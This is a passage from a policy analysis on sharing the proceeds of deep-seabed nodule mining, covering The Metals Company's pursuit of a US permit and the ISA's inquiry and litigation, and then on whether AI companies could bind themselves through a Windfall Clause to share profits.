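Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet estimated how much money there would be to share. They assumed that three nodule mines would open in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in 2028 and three more in 2031, each paying the much-discussed royalty of 2% at first and 6% later. They subtracted $13 million a year for the Authority's running costs and a quarter of the royalties for land-based producers, but nothing for the Enterprise or for repaying members. In each year from 2028 to 2030, sales of $5.55 billion would yield royalties of $111 million, leaving about $70 million to share.

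Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet's figures are based on the Authority's MIT model. They tripled the revenue that Daniel Wilde and colleagues had estimated with it in 2023 for two mines. That estimate is the nearest equivalent to an official projection, because the Authority's own work on sharing has used notional sums. All the amounts below are annual averages in 2018 dollars.

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
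|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sales, six mines | $5.55 billion | $12.6 billion | $16.05 billion |
| Royalties, six mines | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Left to share, six mines | $70 million | $365 million | $709 million |
| Left to share, two mines | $15 million | $113 million | $228 million |
| Average African state, six mines | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state, six mines | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |

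At its highest, the income from six mines would be about 10 cents a year per person in the member states. Zambia would receive $2.8 million a year, or 0.014% of its national income. The Marshall Islands would receive $11,000 a year at first, compared with the $31 million it has earned each year from selling access to its tuna. Pardo forecast $6 billion a year, including some oil and gas, or about $45 billion in 2018 dollars.

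Greenpeace campaigns for a moratorium, and the study ends by supporting one, but the total doesn't seem to exaggerate the case against mining and may even be too high. Multiplying the two-mine estimate by three assumes that prices stay the same, but six full-sized mines would produce more than a fifth as much manganese as all the mines on land do now, which would probably lower the price. The opening date of 2028 also looks optimistic, because there are no mining regulations. The royalty rates are only proposals, but even if the Authority charged twice as much and paid nothing to land-based producers, there would be only about 27 cents a year for each person.

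The figures for individual countries are less reliable. Brazil would receive more than Nigeria, and South Africa more than Congo, although Nigeria and Congo are poorer and have more people. This is apparently because the weight for unequal opportunity, in this version, rises with a country's predicted income. The data also list total national income instead of income per person, so large economies gain at the expense of small ones. The average African state would get 0.49% of the money, while an equal split among the 137 countries in the data would give it 0.73%. A formula that actually favoured poor countries would probably give most African and Pacific states more, but it could not increase the total.

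Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet calculate that contractors would keep 94% to 98% of the revenue, but they acknowledge that this is before the cost of building and running the mines. If those costs were high, the contractors might make no profit.

### Why has nothing arrived?

One explanation is that seabed mining has never been commercially attractive. If that is right, we would expect nobody to mine nodules or similar deposits under any legal system, and companies to lose interest when metal prices fall. The record fits this well. The four consortia that received American licences in 1984 never mined, and private investment had almost stopped by 1990. Coastal states are a useful test because they can license mining in their own waters without the Authority. Papua New Guinea gave Nautilus a mining lease in 2011, but the company collapsed before it produced anything. The Cook Islands has its own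 seabed minerals law and large nodule fields, but no commercial mine.

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet cite recent technical assessments of nodules near the Cook Islands and American Samoa, which also found that it would be hard to mine them profitably at current prices. Opponents of mining published the assessments, so they are weaker evidence than companies' failure to mine where they were allowed to. Some investors disagree. Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company, invested $85.2 million in The Metals Company in June 2025. That shows confidence in the business, but it would pay for only a small part of a mine.

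Another explanation is that the 1994 Agreement removed the means of delivering benefits, including the funding of the Enterprise and the fixed payment schedule. If this were right, there would be working mines whose owners made money while humanity received little. There are no such mines, so losing the 1982 royalties and profit shares has not yet cost anyone money. The one clear exception is the fixed fee, which was due even before production. At the 1982 rate, the 31 contractors would now owe $31 million a year, about three times the Authority's annual budget when Technical Study 31 appeared. Fewer companies would have signed at that price, but those that did would have paid the world something for holding a site, whether or not they mined it.

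Members may instead have caused the failure by never finishing the rules. If so, companies with money and equipment should be waiting for permission, and some should be looking for a way around the Authority. There has been evidence of this since 2021. Nauru used the two-year deadline on behalf of a company that wanted to mine, and that company has since sought American permission instead. Contractors also blame the missing rules for their low spending. But unfinished rules do not explain the failure in the 1990s and 2000s, when no company was pressing for mining regulations, or why coastal waters have no mines either.

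Poor commercial prospects therefore explain most of the lack of mining since 1994, and unfinished rules have become a second obstacle in the past few years. For states that support a moratorium, the delay is partly deliberate, because they would rather leave the nodules where they are than accept an unknown amount of damage for a few cents per person. The 1994 terms have had less effect so far, but they will matter much more if mining begins, because they determine who can block a higher royalty or a sharing formula.

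A profitable mine outside the Authority's system would change this assessment. It would show that the metals were worth mining and that the lack of rules had held the industry back. It would also leave the Authority trying to collect royalties from a company that had never signed a contract to pay them.

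## What happens when a mining company turns to a state outside the treaty?

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has sought rights to the same part of the Pacific seabed from both the Authority and the American government. Two of its subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), hold exploration contracts with the Authority. Nauru sponsors the first and Tonga the second. A third, The Metals Company USA, has applied to the American government for permission to mine much of the area that NORI and TOML explore. The United States has never joined the Convention, so it has not accepted the duty to share.

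### The route through Nauru

NORI's contract gave it fifteen years to explore, starting on 22 July 2011. In late 2022 Allseas, an offshore engineering company working with NORI, drove a collector across the site and lifted about 3,000 tonnes of nodules to a ship. The trial showed that the equipment could work, but NORI still needed a separate contract to mine commercially, and the Authority had no rules for granting one.

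Nauru had already tried to hurry the Authority. In June 2021 its president, Lionel Aingimea, notified the Council that NORI intended to apply for a mining contract. This triggered the two-year rule in the 1994 Agreement, setting a deadline of 9 July 2023. If an application is pending when the deadline passes, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" it based on the Convention's general norms and any rules the Council has adopted provisionally.

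States disagreed about what those words required. Some read them as a single instruction, which would seem to oblige the Council to approve any qualified applicant. Others concluded that the Council could refuse, because there would be little point in considering an application it had to approve.

Nobody has had to settle the question, because NORI did not apply when the deadline passed. A provisional contract would have been hard to finance, because a bank lending for a mine would want to know the royalty rate, the environmental limits and whether the contract would remain in force once permanent rules were adopted, and the Authority could not have answered. The rule put pressure on the Council to negotiate faster, but missing the deadline had no consequences for the Council as long as no company was willing to mine on such uncertain terms.

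Waiting was also risky for the company, because it could spend years preparing for mining rules that a large minority of members did not want to adopt. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### The route through Washington

The Metals Company announced its plan to mine under American law in March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump signed Executive Order 14285. The order directs federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The company's American subsidiary applied under the 1980 mining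 law five days after the order was signed.

In the order, Trump told officials to report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits of such mining would be feasible. But that request does not oblige anyone to pay. The order contains no rate and names no recipient, and a president can revoke it at any time.

Only American citizens can obtain a permit under the 1980 law, but a company incorporated in the United States counts as a citizen. The Metals Company had gained access to the reserved areas in a similar way, through subsidiaries incorporated in Nauru and Tonga.

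The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) decides on the applications. Until recently, a company first applied for an exploration licence and later went through a second review for a commercial recovery permit. In January 2026, NOAA adopted a rule that lets a qualified company seek both in one application. The licence and permit remain separate authorisations, as NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* explains, but the public can now comment on both at once.

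This saves the most time for a company that has already explored its site. NORI and TOML had collected years of survey data under their contracts with the Authority. In July 2026 Greenpeace told the Council that NORI's data had directly informed the American applications. If so, exploring under the Authority's system helped the company apply to mine outside it.

NOAA's findings so far have been preliminary. In July the United States told the Council that it had received applications that met the law's information requirements but had not approved any. In August NOAA published a notice of the consolidated application, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). By the end of September NOAA had certified an exploration application from the company. Certification means NOAA has found that the applicant meets the legal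 requirements for a licence, such as having enough money and suitable technology, but it does not allow the company to start work.

Two conservation groups sued NOAA over the certification on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains their complaint that NOAA withheld the environmental studies and the evidence that the company qualified. A victory could delay the project, but because the claim is about disclosure, a judge could accept it without deciding whether the United States may license mining in the Area.

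On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision was public by early December. NOAA has never issued a commercial recovery permit, and Lockheed Martin now holds the only two existing NOAA exploration licences, both from 1984.

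### What would humanity receive?

Under current American law, a company mining with a US permit would owe humanity nothing, because Congress repealed the old seabed tax in 1997 and the 1980 law charges no royalty. The example mine, with $1 billion of sales, would pay the Authority $20 million a year and later $60 million under the much-discussed royalty, but no royalty under an American permit. If it earned a taxable profit of $200 million, the American government could collect up to $42 million in federal corporation tax, but would have no duty to send any of it abroad.

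Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, might still receive a payment under its sponsorship agreement with NORI. Greenpeace argues that the agreement, as revised in May 2025, shows that NORI was preparing to mine outside the treaty. Any payment would be in return for Nauru's sponsorship, and the other members would have no claim to it.

The company has reason to keep its contracts with the Authority while applying for an American permit, because each gives it something the other does not.

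| | Contract with the Authority | American permit |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals kept off the site | Companies that member states sponsor | Other American companies |
| Payment to humanity | A royalty, once the members agree on a rate | None |
| Income tax | Goes to the sponsoring state | Goes to the United States |
| Main risk to the company | Members may never finish the mining rules | Members may refuse to recognise its ownership of the metal |

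If NORI lost its contract, the Authority could offer the site to a Chinese or Indian contractor, and an American permit would not keep that contractor away. By holding both the contract and the permit, the company protects the site from nearly every possible rival, so the contract is useful even if the company never mines under the Authority's rules.

### Does the common heritage rule bind the United States?

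The United States has not joined the Convention, so those who think American permits are unlawful rely mainly on customary international law. These rules bind all states because states generally follow them and believe they must.

They can point to a good deal of support. The United States voted for the 1970 declaration, and more than 170 states have since accepted the common heritage principle by treaty. Britain, France, Germany and Japan once had their own licensing laws for the seabed, but all four joined the Convention and now sponsor contractors through the Authority. At the July 2026 session, members unanimously upheld the Authority's exclusive mandate over mining in the Area. France and Spain said that unilateral activities there fell outside international law.

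Another argument rests on the fact that the United States has signed the 1994 Agreement but not ratified it. A state in that position should not defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, and the executive order could count as evidence of that intention.

The opposing argument is that members follow the rule because they promised to in the Convention. When France applies to the Authority for a contract, this does not show that France would consider itself bound without the treaty, let alone that the United States is bound. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can also remain exempt from it. The United States passed its own mining law in 1980, issued licences in 1984 and has kept the law in force. Supporters of the permits also repeat the old American argument that mining, like fishing, is a freedom of the high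 seas.

Whether the common heritage principle binds the United States as customary law probably depends on the part of the principle in question. The United States disclaims sovereignty over the Area, so the ban on national ownership is nearly undisputed. A customary duty to mine only through the Authority has wide support, but the American objection to it is more than forty years old. The case for a customary duty to pay is weakest, because even the Authority's members have not agreed on a royalty or a sharing formula. A court that found the United States bound by the whole principle would still struggle to work out what the country owed.

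It is also unclear which court could rule on the matter. The Seabed Disputes Chamber hears disputes involving member states, the Authority and its contractors, and the United States is none of these. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state consents, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Before issuing a permit, NOAA must find under the 1980 law that the mining will not conflict with a treaty in force for the United States, but that test does not mention customary international law. In July the Authority's members discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion. The opinion would not bind the United States, though it might influence banks, insurers and ports in member states.

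### The Authority's inquiry

Since the Authority has no power over the United States, it has focused on the company's subsidiaries that fall under the treaty. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were failing to comply with their contracts, including through "direct or indirect actions". In January 2026 the Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors for information. All of them replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI also argued that the inquiry was unlawful because the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors in this way.

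The Legal and Technical Commission was not satisfied and decided to question two contractors further. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reproduces the three questions that NORI received in March:

- Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might contribute to the appropriation of the Area or its resources outside the Convention?
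- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights under its contract?
- Did any of this include sharing its exploration data with anyone outside the contract?

The first question is hard to answer because NORI has not applied for an American permit. The applicant is The Metals Company USA, which is legally a separate company. If one woman owns a bakery company and a taxi company, the bakery's creditors cannot normally seize the taxis. Ekaterina Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the separation is even sharper between sister companies than between a parent and its subsidiary. The question about data partly avoids this difficulty. If NORI gave its survey results to a sister company for the American application, that was NORI's own act, although the Authority would still have to show that doing so broke the contract.

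NORI would not automatically lose its site if it were found non-compliant. The Convention allows the Authority to suspend or terminate a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but only if they continue after a warning. The contractor must also have a reasonable chance to go to court before the Authority carries out its decision. These protections are valuable to an honest contractor facing hostile governments, but they also give a company with a second application in progress time to pursue it.

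### The first cases in Hamburg

NORI did not answer the questions by the 31 May deadline. It had asked the Commission in April to explain the procedure and the legal basis for the inquiry, but the Commission's chair replied that she could not take a position before the members met. On 5 June NORI and TOML brought cases against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases, meaning disputes between parties rather than requests for legal advice.

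NORI asked the judges to declare that the Authority had denied it due process by identifying it as a possible rule-breaker without disclosing the evidence or giving it a fair chance to respond. NORI also asked them to order a halt to the inquiry until they ruled. The Authority replied that it had only asked questions, and that the Convention bars the Chamber from reviewing the Authority's discretionary powers.

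Before the hearing, the Chamber's president told both sides to avoid any step that might undermine a later order. NORI had asked for such a direction, but it led the Authority's lawyers to advise the Commission to stop considering NORI's application to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. NORI then had to argue that the direction did not prevent the Authority from granting the extension. The Commission resumed its work a week later.

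On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered temporary measures that were much narrower than those NORI had requested.

| What NORI requested | What the Chamber ordered |
|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry and take no further steps in it | The inquiry may continue, with due process |
| Do not adopt, publish or rely on any findings | No such ban |
| Do not let the inquiry harm the application for an extension | The Authority must follow due process in both procedures; the judges recorded its promise to keep them separate |
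| Do not aggravate the dispute | Both sides must refrain from doing so and must cooperate |

The Authority also has to explain its procedure and its questions so that NORI can answer them properly. The judges thought that money might not later repair the harm of losing the chance to take part in a decision. They accepted that they could not replace the Authority's judgement with their own, but held that due process is not discretionary. TOML obtained similar measures in its own case.

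All sides found something to welcome in the orders. The Metals Company (2026) called them an important development for the rule of law, and PINA reported that Nauru's government described the ruling as a decision in NORI's favour. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* noted that the judges had not ruled on the merits of the claims. Antsygina regards the orders as a real gain for all contractors, because they now know they can enforce their procedural rights in court.

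The Chamber still has to confirm that it has jurisdiction and decide whether the Authority treated the companies unfairly. It may also have to consider the relationship between the sister companies. Judge Kittichaisaree raised the possibility, in a separate declaration, that the contractors were misusing their separate legal personality to evade treaty obligations. Antsygina expects the final judgment to show whether the Authority can discipline a contractor that keeps a second option outside the treaty. But NORI has insisted that its case is not about whether it broke its contract, so the judges could rule without answering that question.

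The judges stated in the NORI order that a contractor acquires no independent title to the Area's resources, and that its right to explore or mine them comes from the Convention's system. This may prove more important than the temporary measures, because The Metals Company USA could not rely on NORI's contract to prove that it owns any nodules it sells from NORI's site. It would have only its American permit, which other countries may not accept.

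### An extension for NORI

Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July 2026. Under the Authority's rules, the Commission must recommend an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to meet its contract but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control. It must also do so if economic conditions do not justify mining. The International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026) shows that NORI relied on both grounds, so it was arguing that economic conditions did not justify mining while its sister company was applying to mine commercially in the same region. The Commission based its conclusion on the first ground and found that NORI had acted in good faith.

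Costa Rica and Chile told the Council that a contractor's compliance record should count when it seeks an extension. Greenpeace warned that if an extension came without consequences, companies might take it as permission to mine unilaterally. Many other delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, as the Authority had promised the judges. France, Germany and several other states insisted that approval should not limit any later action against NORI, and the Council stated this in its final decision of the session.

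The Council had good legal reasons to grant the extension. Refusing it because of suspicions that the Council had not yet investigated would have given NORI a much stronger case in Hamburg. But its approach takes time. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) gives the Commission until the end of the first part of the 2027 session to explain its questions, and the contractors until the end of the second part to answer them. If the second part takes place in July, as usual, The Metals Company could have had an American permit for more than six months by the time its subsidiaries must reply.

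TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, and the Council does not meet again until March, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Authority's procedures keep a contract in force if the Council cannot meet in time to decide whether to extend it. The members will therefore probably face the same choice in 2027, when they may know whether the United States has issued a permit.

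### Sponsors, partners and customers

The Authority can also put pressure on sponsoring states. In July the Council urged them to report any non-compliance by their contractors and what they had done about it. Nauru or Tonga could end its sponsorship, and its contractor would then need another member state to sponsor it. But a sponsor that hopes to earn money from a mine has little reason to obstruct the company that would run it. Nauru sent its vice-president, Lionel Aingimea, to Hamburg to argue on NORI's side. As president, he had started the two-year clock.

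The company's business partners may be more vulnerable, because they come from countries that belong to the Authority. Allseas, which is Swiss and Dutch, has agreed to provide the technology and infrastructure for the American project. Korea Zinc of South Korea has invested in the company, and Pacific Metals of Japan has processed a large sample of its nodules. Under Article 137 of the Convention, members may not recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the Convention's rules. A member could therefore forbid its companies to supply the equipment, or turn a cargo of nodules away from its ports.

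A government that used these powers to stop its own companies from taking part might lose jobs and a source of metal to a country that did not, and it might provoke the United States. Member states' leverage would also be limited. The 1980 law requires the mining ship to fly the American flag, so no member state would control it as the flag state. And if the company could refine its nodules and sell the metal in the United States, it would have less need for member countries' ports and customers.

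The company's choice depends on how much it would lose by staying outside the treaty. Suppose that buyers worried about legal trouble pay 10% less for metal mined under an American permit. The example mine would lose $100 million a year, so it would do better to pay the Authority a 6% royalty, or $60 million, and sell at the full price. If American refineries took the nodules and the discount fell to 1%, the mine would lose only $10 million, and even a 2% royalty, or $20 million, would cost more than leaving. The Authority's delay also makes leaving more attractive, because a low royalty is of little use to a company that cannot get a mining contract.

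A duty to share benefits is only as strong as the company's need for the legal title, markets or partners that treaty members control. Members could strengthen the duty by closing their ports to metal mined outside the treaty, or by finishing the rules that would let companies mine under it.

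## Can an AI company bind itself by contract to share its profits?

The Metals Company's American subsidiary can plan to mine without paying the Authority partly because it never signed a contract with the Authority. Supporters of the Windfall Clause want AI companies to sign profit-sharing contracts before any company has a serious prospect of a windfall. Bostrom sketched the idea in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that a company might promise humanity all its profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how such a contract might work. A company would voluntarily sign with a "distributor", a charity, trust or fund that would receive the money and use it for the common good. The company would owe large sums only if its profits reached a size that no company has yet achieved.

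### What would a company owe?

O'Keefe and colleagues gave an example schedule of payments. Its brackets are based on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, because a profit that is huge by today's standards might be ordinary in a much larger economy. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

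| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars, if the world produces $110 trillion | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

The dollar amounts are based on Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend*, a later proposal that builds on the clause. Valenti puts 0.25% of gross world product at about $275 billion, which implies a world economy of about $110 trillion.

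A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $110 billion, 1% of the next $990 billion ($9.9 billion) and 20% of the remaining $900 billion ($180 billion). The total would be about $190 billion, or 9.5% of its profit and about $23 for each person in the world. If the world economy were $125 trillion, the brackets would start higher and the same company would owe $161 billion.

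The 1% bracket would raise little, but O'Keefe and colleagues included it because a company that had made small payments for years would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. They also expected the distributor to learn how to spend money while the sums were modest. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this bracket. Apple made more than $130 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, so it would now owe a little over $200 million.

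Like the 1982 seabed profit share, the schedule charges higher rates only on higher slices of profit, so the total owed never jumps when a company crosses a threshold. But its rates depend only on the size of the profit, while the seabed rates rose with the return on investment, so even a small mine could reach the top bracket.

### May directors promise the money away?

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away $190 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake, but they require corporate gifts to be reasonable. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this question, shareholders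 disputed whether a gift to a museum cost 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%. The court approved a settlement that included the gift without deciding which figure was right.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge should assess the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in a $268 trillion world economy. The clause would require that company to pay $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they estimated the cost in 2019 at $649 million. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year, whereas the more usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum. For comparison, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave $447 million in cash.

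Share options are a precedent for judging a promise by what was known when it was made. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options on which he later gained more than $5.3 billion. Earlier that year, investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. The options were probably reasonable pay at a time when nobody knew what the company would become, though they look absurdly generous in hindsight.

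Directors could also point to what the company gets in return. Customers may think better of it, and researchers may prefer to work there. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages, though such companies may differ from others in many ways. The clause might also make a government less likely to seize the company's profits. The Belgian mining company Union Minière feared this after making a fortune from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had made.

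The argument that signing costs little weakens as a windfall becomes likely. If a company has an even chance of earning $2 trillion a year, starting five years from now, the expected cost of signing at the same discount rate is about $650 billion, roughly 600 times the cost in the 2060 example. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this limit, writing that signing would not in itself breach the directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent", and that companies should become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. The cheapest time for the leading developers to sign has probably passed, since investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in 2026, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips.

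Signing late would not necessarily be unlawful. Under the illustrative schedule, the payment stays below 10% of profit until profit reaches about $2.1 trillion. At $5 trillion it is about 16%, close to the share the objectors alleged in the museum case. The benefits of signing would grow too, because a company about to earn trillions has more reason to fear a punitive tax.

Some AI companies also have more freedom than an ordinary corporation to sign a contract sharing their profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public mission alongside the owners' returns, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. But directors who may sign such a contract are under little pressure to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders can elect, remove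 or sue a corporation's directors.

### Could anyone enforce it?

#### A contract or a gift?

Courts enforce bargains more readily than promises of gifts, so the distributor should promise something in return. It could agree to set up charitable programmes and publicise the company's part in them. The services need not be worth $190 billion, because judges do not usually ask whether the two sides of a bargain are equal in value.

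If a court still saw the clause as a gift, the distributor could invoke a rule that protects people who act on a promise. Suppose a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. If the university has gone on with its fundraising campaign in the meantime, the donor's estate must pay the rest. Many American courts are especially willing to enforce promises to charities, but those in California and New York still want evidence that somebody relied on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that creating a distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would be enough.

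#### Who could sue?

As the other party to the contract, the distributor could sue, but it might prefer not to if the company had chosen and paid for it. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the company pay the distributor's legal fees, which would remove one reason not to sue. If the distributor were a charity, the state attorney general could usually take action against managers who misused its money, but would have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore borrow a proposal from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne for "contract plaintiffs", outsiders with a contractual right to monitor a charity's managers and sue them. For the Windfall Clause, it would be wise to let these outsiders sue the company as well if the distributor failed to collect.

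Shareholders might sue to stop the payments. They would normally have three years from the signing to challenge the directors' decision, and later payments would not restart that period. This time limit protected the contract well when a windfall seemed decades away, but if a company signed in 2026 and earned a windfall in 2028, its shareholders could still sue.

Even a successful challenge might not stop the payments. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso objected to its sale, a Delaware judge thought they would probably win, but refused to rewrite the deal because the buyer had never agreed to other terms. A distributor that had acted in good faith could claim the same protection. Its claim would be weaker if it had signed the contract when the company was about to receive a windfall, knowing that the directors were probably breaching their duties. In the 1985 takeover fight over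 the cosmetics company Revlon, the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual rights because that bidder had helped Revlon to shut out a rival.

#### What could a court order?

Once a company has reported its profit, the distributor's claim is for a debt. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a collection of materials for law students, lists the remedies an American court can grant, which include ordering a party to pay a sum due under a contract, awarding damages and requiring the party to perform its promise.

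A breach before the windfall is harder to remedy. If a company broke the contract while its prospects were uncertain, the distributor would lose only a chance of payment, and a judge might dismiss that loss as speculative. The contract could name a panel of experts to value the chance, but the company would want experts who doubted that the windfall would come. A promise of shares might be easier to enforce than a promise of money, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something the claimant cannot buy elsewhere.

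A heavy penalty for breach would strengthen the incentive to pay, but American contract law traditionally forbids penalties that exceed a reasonable estimate of the loss. In *Merger Remedies Unbound*, Aggarwal, Choi and Min (2025) describe a recent change in Delaware law that permits such penalties in merger agreements. They also found that Delaware courts respect merger terms that require a party to complete the deal. Drafters of a Windfall Clause could not count on the same treatment, because the clause is not a merger agreement.

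Without a penalty, refusing to pay may be worth the risk. If a company owed $190 billion and had a one-in-five chance of winning in court, making the distributor sue would save it $38 billion on average, minus legal fees, which would be a small fraction of that even for a very expensive team of lawyers.

#### Could the parties change the deal?

The company and the distributor could amend or cancel the contract whenever both agreed. A charity short of money might accept $5 billion today in place of a claim that could be worth hundreds of billions or nothing, and its managers could defend this as prudent. Trustees would be harder to buy off, because they must act for the beneficiaries, who can sue them. The contract could also require a court to approve any change.

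O'Keefe and colleagues themselves left some room for changes. They would let an independent body decide whether a well-designed tax should replace some or all of the payments, so that a company did not pay twice. They also suggested that a trust might make a lucrative offer for the company or its assets, perhaps with the consent of a majority of living beneficiaries. Nobody has ever organised a vote of that size. The purchase would return part of the money to investors and so make signing more attractive, but it would be a bad deal for humanity if the trust overpaid.

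#### A company too powerful for a court

A company earning 1% of the world's output might bribe or threaten officials, or use its own AI to outmatch the distributor's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a record of enforcing their judgments. They also suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They admit that these measures can't fully prevent such abuses.

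The objection applies to most ways of sharing a windfall, including taxation, because tax collectors would have to deal with the same company. But a government has its own reasons to collect taxes, and it might make much less effort to help a charity take $190 billion from a domestic company and spend most of it abroad.

### Keeping profits out of reach

A signatory could try to book its profits in a company that had not signed. The Authority has faced a similar problem with The Metals Company, which applied in Washington through a company legally separate from those that hold contracts with the Authority. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign and that the profits of all its subsidiaries count, wherever they are earned. A parent's accounts already include the earnings of subsidiaries in which it holds a majority. This seems a good answer for an ordinary corporate group,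 but it works less well for a company that the same founder owns separately.

Selling the technology to an outsider would not necessarily help the shareholders. Suppose a model would earn its owner $3 trillion, half of it owed under the clause. If the owner sold the model for $2 trillion, the price would count as profit, so half would go to the distributor and shareholders would keep $1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. Shareholders would do as well only if the buyer paid the full $3 trillion, and then the distributor would also receive its full share.

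That reply assumes the signatory receives the price. The signatory could instead move the model into a new company and give that company's shares to its own shareholders, without recording any profit. The contract would have to forbid such a transfer unless the new company signed too. Creditors can sometimes undo a transfer that a debtor made to avoid paying them, but if the transfer came before the windfall, a judge might doubt that there was any debt to avoid.

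Reinvestment is a bigger loophole because it is legal and often sensible. If the company with a profit of $2 trillion spends another $1 trillion on research and deducts the cost at once, its profit falls to $1 trillion and its payment falls from $190 billion to $8.9 billion. It may owe more later if the research succeeds, but a company that keeps expanding could put off the large payments for many years.

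O'Keefe and colleagues worried more about the opposite danger. They wanted accounting rules that would let companies reinvest prudently without a penalty, but left those rules to future work. They also considered basing payments on a company's market value, which its managers cannot easily lower without upsetting shareholders. A company with no profit might then owe cash it did not have. Paying in shares would avoid this and give the distributor part of any value that reinvestment created.

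### Competitors who do not sign

Investors may prefer a company that hasn't promised to share its profits. If two developers are equally likely to earn $2 trillion a year, the one that has signed a profit-sharing clause will have $190 billion less for its owners, and may find it harder to raise money for chips. The clause could then help a less generous competitor to outcompete it.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could issue new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits, so that later investors would not bear the cost of the pledge. This would help the company raise money, but it could also greatly weaken the pledge. A start-up might sign when it had 100 shares and then sell 900 exempt ones to pay for its growth. If the clause applied only to the profits belonging to the original shares, it would cover only a tenth of the company's shares.

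It would be better for all the leading developers to sign together, though competition authorities might want to examine an agreement among rivals. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied whether rivals would want to sign such an agreement. They adapted an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI. Each company has a randomly assigned capability and chooses how safe to be, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone.

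In the model, companies cut safety because they dislike losing. This dislike is called "enmity", and it is 0 if a company considers a rival's victory as good as its own and 1 if it considers it as bad as a disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster.

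Under the clause, the winner gives part of the prize to good causes, which the other companies also value to some extent. Losing is then less painful, and enmity falls:

new enmity = enmity × (1 − share pledged) ÷ (1 − share pledged × dislike of donating)

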